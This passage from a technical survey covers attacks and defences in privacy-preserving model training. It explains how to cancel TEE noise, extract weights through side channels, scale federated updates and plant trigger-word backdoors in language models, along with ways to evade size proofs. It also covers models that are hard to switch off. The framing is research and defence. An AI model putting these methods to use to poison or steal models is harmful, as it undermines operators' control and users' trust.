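An attacker doesn't always need a public base model. In some designs, the TEE also adds random noise to the activations before sending them to the GPU. Calculating the effect of fresh noise each time would be too slow, so the TEE prepares a few noise vectors in advance and mixes them in random proportions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows why this is unsafe. If the only stored vector is (1, 2), the noise is always a multiple of it, so the attacker can cancel the noise by doubling the first noisy activation and subtracting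 the second. With more stored vectors, the attacker needs more observations but can cancel the noise in the same way, and then work out the secret order of the weights. The attack recovered the secrets of one Llama 3 8B layer in about six minutes.

### Offsite tuning with a compressed model

In offsite tuning, the client never receives the full model. *Offsite-Tuning* (2023) describes the procedure:

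1. The owner divides the model into a small trainable part, which the paper calls the adapter, and a large frozen part.
2. The owner compresses the frozen part into a rougher version, called the emulator, and sends it to the client with the adapter.
3. The client trains the adapter on its private data, using the emulator in place of the frozen part.
4. The client returns the adapter, and the owner fits it to the full model.

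The client's raw data never leaves its device, and compression reduces the memory and computation the client needs. But the emulator has to resemble the full model closely enough that an adapter trained on the emulator also works in the full model. The client could keep a very good emulator and use it almost as well as the full model, so the owner has to give up some secrecy, some quality, or both.

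The method doesn't fully protect the client either, because the returned adapter, like any trained model, can reveal some of the private data. Since only the owner has the full model, the client also has to send its later prompts to the owner or run the finished model in a TEE.

### Enclaves at hospitals and banks

Institutions can run more demanding protection than phones can. Intel's federated learning system OpenFL can use SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs, on the participants' own servers. Daly and colleagues explain that using SGX protects the model owner's intellectual property and lets the central server check which code produced each update. With key release, a hospital can train on its records without seeing the weights.

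SGX runs on the CPU, which makes it slow for large language models. A hospital with newer equipment could use a confidential VM and a protected GPU instead.

The hospital owns the server, so it has all the access and time it needs for a physical attack, which Intel does not promise to prevent. Enclaves are therefore a good safeguard against curious staff or an intruder in the hospital's network. To guard against a determined participant, the model's owner would also need contracts, inspections or machines kept outside the participant's building.

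### Training across strangers' machines

Volunteers could also train a large model together, each running only a few of its layers. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes rewarding them with rights to use the finished model. These rights would be worth little if anyone could copy the model and offer it more cheaply from a data center. The paper therefore requires the model to be unextractable, meaning nobody can obtain a usable copy with less computing power than training one from scratch would take.

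Giving each volunteer only a few layers isn't enough, because an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every part. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, prevent this by regularly changing the weights on both sides of each boundary. If $V$ is the last matrix before the boundary and $U$ is the first one after it, the participants pick a random invertible matrix $T$ and replace

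$$V \rightarrow VT, \qquad U \rightarrow T^{-1}U$$

The two adjustments cancel, so the model behaves as before. For example, using single numbers instead of matrices, suppose $V = 2$ and $U = 3$, which multiply to 6. A change with $T = 5$ multiplies $V$ by 5 and divides $U$ by 5, giving 10 and 0.6. A second change with $T = 0.5$ gives 5 and 1.2. Each pair still multiplies to 6, but an attacker who combines the 10 from the first change with the 1.2 from the second gets 12. In a model with a width of 2,048, the correction the attacker lacks is a matrix with about 4 million entries. Participants discard each $T$ after using it, and newcomers have to wait for two changes before they join.

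The changes did little harm in experiments. Two language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, performed the same after 10,000 changes, as long as the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights. Three sizes of GPT-2 trained with the method reached almost the same final loss as with normal training (3.17 instead of 3.16 for the largest), and training took 1.6% longer. The method needs a compatible optimizer, and Long and colleagues used one called Muon.

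They also tested an attacker who had collected every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, each from a different time. The assembled model was initially no better than a random one. Repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. That would put a large model beyond the reach of most attackers, but it falls short of the 2024 definition, which requires more than 100%.

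The rest of the security case is argument. An attacker who saw the same input pass through the model at two different times could calculate the missing correction directly. Long and colleagues argue that this would be impractical and easy to prevent. They also estimate the chance that an attacker collects a matching set of layers as roughly

$$(N-2)\,(3pR)^S$$

for $N$ changes, $S$ parts of the model, $R$ copies of each part, and an attacker with a share $p$ of the machines. With 16 parts, 10 copies and a change every 30 seconds for a year, an attacker with 0.5% of the machines would have about 1 chance in 14 million. With 2%, the formula gives a value far above 1, so it offers no assurance at all. Everything depends on preventing one person from registering many machines. All the experiments simulated the network on a single computer.

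The method protects only the weights, and the participants can see the training data. It also makes the model hard for anyone to inspect or switch off. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown.

### Copying a model through its answers

*MirageNet* (2026) describes how an attacker without access to a model's weights can still collect pairs of inputs and outputs and train a replica on them. Long and colleagues trace such attacks from online prediction services in 2016 to language models in 2020. In 2024, researchers recovered the weights of one layer of a commercial language model with a limited number of queries.

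A copy made this way usually reproduces only part of the model's behaviour. Making one usually takes tens of thousands of queries, according to Zhang and colleagues. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, attackers without the weights reached 62.5% accuracy on average, compared with 91.1% for those who had them. But the attackers without the weights had only about 670 to 3,900 labelled examples for each text task, so an attacker who gathered more could do better.

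Companies that run a model on their own servers can limit how many queries each customer sends. On a device, the TEE would have to count the queries, using a counter that the owner can't reset. Revealing less in each answer also helps. Zhang and colleagues found that all 24 popular Android apps they checked showed only the model's final choice, without its confidence. A language model has to reveal more, because the user needs the whole text.

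### Measuring the chip from outside

A working processor gives off weak electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers it handles. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) explains that cameras, drones and other devices outside data centers are especially exposed because attackers can get close to them and the devices often have little protection against tampering.

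*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used these signals to recover weights from NVIDIA GPUs. The attacker feeds known inputs to the model and records the signals. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how many bits would change inside the chip, then checks which prediction best fits the recordings.

Researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny image model by placing a probe directly above the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. They needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, while an earlier attack had needed millions. The chip uses each weight several times, and combining data from three of those moments reduced the number of recordings to about 10,000 in one case. The researchers made the task easier by choosing inputs for which each result depended on only one unknown weight.

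Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna behind glass, one meter from an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B. For three of the model's matrices, they assumed the attacker already knew seven weights and searched 5,106 possible values for the eighth. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The weights leak at that distance, but the researchers say exploiting the leak isn't yet practical.

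They argue that an attacker may not need the whole model. If a company has fine-tuned a public model with LoRA, only the adapter is secret. For Gemma-2-9B, that can mean fewer than 5 million weights to recover instead of about 9 billion. But they didn't extract an adapter, and even one this small has more than 15,000 times as many weights as the layer they recovered. Recovering each weight in a language model could require testing up to $2^{44}$ (about 18 trillion) combinations. The attacker would also have to hold the other inputs constant, which is difficult because a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers.

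Metal shielding would keep the signals from reaching the antenna, but an owner could still open the device and put a probe on the chip. Designers can make the signals harder to match to particular weights by mixing random values into the calculations or shuffling their order.

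## Poisoned updates that nobody is allowed to inspect

A client that can't copy a model may still be able to corrupt it by sending a poisoned update, one designed to damage the model or change its behaviour. Poisoned updates are usually caught by comparing them with other clients' updates. Secure aggregation prevents this comparison because it reveals only the total of all the updates to the server.

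### How one client can take over the average

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data are training a model that is nearly finished, so honest updates are small. For one weight, nine of them send a change of 0.1. The tenth wants the average to be 1 and sends

$$10 \times 1 - 9 \times 0.1 = 9.1$$

The ten values add up to 10, so the weight changes by 1, as the attacker wanted. The attacker has to guess what the others will send, but a rough guess is enough when honest updates are close to zero. If the server could cap each client's value at 0.2, the attacker could raise the average only from 0.1 to 0.11.

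In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) carried out this attack on two image models, and each attack needed only one round. One malicious client among 30 corrupted a model that reads digits by multiplying its update by 30. For a model that recognizes objects, with 40 clients per round, the factor was 100.

An attacker who only wants to make the model less accurate is fairly easy to notice, because the operator can see that training isn't making progress. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker has picked, such as texts containing a certain phrase (the trigger). In one of Lycklama and colleagues' tests, the corrupted model classified green cars as birds.

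How long a backdoor lasts depends on how often honest clients have similar inputs. When the target was a common kind of input, honest updates almost completely erased the backdoor within a few rounds. A backdoor for the European way of writing a 7, which few clients had in their data, lasted at least 200 rounds.

### Backdoors in federated language models

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters with LoRA adapters. Four of the ten clients taught the model to respond negatively whenever a trigger appeared. The clients needed to multiply their updates by only 1.2. The results warrant caution because the model trained without a defence had a perplexity of more than 250,000, worse than guessing tokens at random. Attacks on a model that still writes well might turn out differently.

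*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested a backdoor attack in which all ten clients were honest but trained on question-and-answer data that somebody else had poisoned. The trigger could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly", and the models lost little accuracy on normal questions.

Both attacks continued until training ended, so the evidence on how long a backdoor survives comes from smaller models. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) and *BackFed* (2025) tested models that classify reviews or short messages, and *BackFed* also tested one that predicts text.

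| Study | Source of the poison | Success of the trigger | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4 of 10 clients | 7 to 92% | Attack ran to the end |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10% of the data, spread over honest clients | 93 to 99.5% | Attack ran to the end |
| *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* | One client, every tenth round | Nearly 100% | Persisted for the rest of training |
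| *BackFed* | 10% of clients | Above 95% | Still above 95% after 200 rounds |

A backdoor can last longer when the attacker poisons updates less often. In tests on surveillance models, *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that the backdoor's success rate took 53 rounds to settle below 25% after constant poisoning, but 250 rounds after occasional poisoning.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Four attackers among ten clients is far more than the share Lycklama and colleagues consider realistic, which is less than 5% of the clients in a round. They note that even 1% of all clients would mean hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system. In Google's earlier keyboard training, 1% of the available phones would have been 355,000. The average phone contributed less than once, so a single hacked phone might never have been chosen. If it had been, it would have had to multiply its update by about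 6,500, the number of phones per round, to determine the average.

This is a strong argument against worrying about hacked phones, but an attacker may have cheaper options. Simulating thousands of phones in software costs much less than breaking into real ones. Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that an attacker can insert poisoned examples into public datasets for $100 or less. This risk matters most for clients that download training data from the internet. Getting millions of people to type a trigger on their phones would be much harder.

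The argument doesn't apply when the clients are institutions, because one compromised hospital among ten is 10% of the clients and probably takes part in every round.

### Proving that an update is small

A client can prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, this works as follows:

1. The client puts each number of its update into a commitment, which hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later.
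2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden numbers are within the limit and reveals nothing else about them.
3. The server checks the proofs, discards updates whose proof fails, and adds up the rest while they are still hidden.

The server limits each update to 1.5 times the median size that clients report. Clients can lie about the size of their updates, but they can't move the median far unless about half of them lie.

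The limit stopped all attacks that lasted one round in the tests. A client that attacked in every round failed to plant a backdoor for common inputs, but its backdoor for rare inputs reached 50% success after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on objects. A larger number of attackers could also defeat the limit. On digits, the backdoor for common inputs almost never worked when attackers made up 6.6% of the clients in a round, but it worked more than half the time when they made up 26.7%.

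Proofs also take a long time to compute for large models. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) removes cheating clients and finishes in three rounds of messages, where the best earlier system needed three to four times as many. On an Apple M4 processor, the proofs it adds to the size check take 7 seconds for an update of about 16,000 numbers. If the time keeps growing in proportion, an adapter with 8.4 million numbers would need about an hour in every training round. Ma and colleagues explicitly leave large language models out of scope. They also assume an honest-but-curious server, and argue that earlier systems with size checks, including Lycklama and colleagues', were claimed to protect updates from a malicious server without a proper proof.

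Adapters create another gap in size proofs. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that clients submit the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, but the change to the model is their product. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and honest clients send either $A = 0.1$ and $B = 1$ or $A = 1$ and $B = 0.1$. Both pairs change the weight by 0.1. An attacker who sends $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ changes it by 1, although honest clients also send each of those values. A size proof for adapters would therefore have to cover the product.

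Other designs check more than an update's size. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients scale all updates to the same length and uses special signatures to stop anyone from submitting twice. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lets a client prove that its update points in roughly the same direction as a public reference. This direction test would catch some small but harmful updates, but an honest hospital with unusual patients might also fail it.

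### Filtering updates inside a TEE

A TEE on the server could decrypt the updates, run any filter on them and release only the average of those that pass. *ByzSFL* (2025) describes a well-known filter called Krum, which measures how far each update is from its nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the smallest total distance.

Chen and colleagues' filter relies on the observation that malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. It links every pair of updates that point in nearly the same direction, then describes each client by its position in the resulting network. It rejects updates from clients whose positions differ from the majority's. In the main test, it caught 95.5% of the poisoned updates and rejected 2.3% of the honest ones. Two older filters caught less than a quarter of the poisoned updates and rejected about half of the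 honest ones.

When clients had very different data, the new filter caught only 56% of the poisoned updates in one type of attack and rejected 15% of the honest ones. It also has to compare every pair of clients, which means 45 comparisons for ten hospitals but 21 million for 6,500 phones.

Filtering in a TEE also puts privacy at risk, because an attacker who breaks the TEE can read individual updates. Adding a filter makes the program in the TEE harder to audit, and the small program that Takagi and Hasegawa run in theirs doesn't check for poisoned updates.

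Google's newer system avoids part of the problem because phones upload data instead of updates, so they can't scale or edit an update. A phone can still upload false data, but the program in the TEE limits how much each upload can change the model.

Attestation can also protect clients from a server that poisons the model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that has no training data of its own but plants a backdoor in a federated language model using text it reconstructs from clients' gradients. Secure aggregation should make this harder by hiding individual gradients. A server TEE could also let clients verify that an approved program did the averaging.

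### Honest code with false data

The server can also ask a client for proof of what code it ran, called attestation, which OpenFL supports through enclaves. A dishonest participant then cannot multiply its update by 30 or craft one by hand without breaking its own enclave. But attestation does not show whether the training data is genuine.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that poisoned data can plant a backdoor even when every client runs the correct program. Spreading the poisoned data across all clients worked best, and poisoning 2% of the data made the trigger work more than 70% of the time. In another test, the trigger almost never worked when one client in ten had poisoned data, but worked more than 60% of the time when four in ten did. Attested code should therefore help against a single dishonest hospital, but much less against a poisoned dataset that many hospitals have downloaded.

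Filters don't reliably solve this either. Krum and an older filter called FreqFed kept attack success close to zero when fewer than half of clients had poisoned data, but failed once poisoned updates were in the majority. FreqFed was also one of the two filters that did badly in Chen and colleagues' tests, where only 40% of clients were malicious, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setup.

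Zhao and colleagues recommend better data cleaning on the client. An attested program could do this before training, so that a dishonest participant couldn't skip it. The program would still have to detect the poisoned data, which is difficult when the trigger is an ordinary word like "Firstly".

### What clipping and noise contribute

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the model, which also limits what one attacker can do. The protection weakens as more attackers join. It also depends on someone enforcing the clipping, since a malicious client won't shrink its own update. Under secure aggregation, enforcement requires either a proof that each update is within the size limit or a TEE.

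In Chen and colleagues' tests, noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ stopped every backdoor, but the model then produced gibberish. A milder form of noise left triggers working 47 to 87% of the time. With thousands of phones, the noise would do less harm to the model, but a single attacker would have little influence even without it.

### A malicious client in split learning

In split learning, a client can poison the activations it sends, even when several institutions hold different data about the same people and only the server has the labels. Liu and colleagues describe how an attack called VILLAIN gets around the missing labels. The client takes an example it knows belongs to the target category and sends that example's activations in place of another's. The size of the gradient the server returns indicates whether the two examples have the same label. Once the client has found enough examples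 in the category, it adds a fixed pattern to their activations, and the server's layers learn to associate the pattern with the category.

In *SecureSplit*, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested five such attacks on image models. One of four clients was malicious and poisoned 1% of the activations. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 43 to 94% of the time. The paper's filter, which discards activations too far from the median, reduced this to 2 to 9%. But the server has to inspect the activations, and the filter would probably be less reliable if a client disguised them to protect its data.

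When clients take turns and pass their layers on, a poisoned head or tail goes straight to the next client. The server can look for signs of poisoning without seeing those layers. SafeSplit, for example, examines how the server's own layers change during each client's turn and undoes the changes if they look suspicious.

*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) has the clients check for poisoning. Each client receives three recent versions of the client-side layers and trains the most trustworthy one to produce a fourth. It then scores all four for signs of poisoning and removes the worst. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the client did this correctly, and the server never sees the layers. With two malicious clients out of ten, the backdoor's success rate on a standard image dataset fell from 93% to 4.5%, with no loss of accuracy. Because the check is applied to the trained layers,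 it can also catch a client that ran the correct program on false data. It still worked when only a quarter of a malicious client's data was poisoned.

For client-side layers with a million parameters, the proof takes less than 10 seconds. A rank-16 adapter on two matrices in each of six layers has about 1.6 million parameters, so the proof might be fast enough for a language model. But Sheybani and colleagues tested only image models and one model for tabular data, and a poisoned adapter may not show the same signs.
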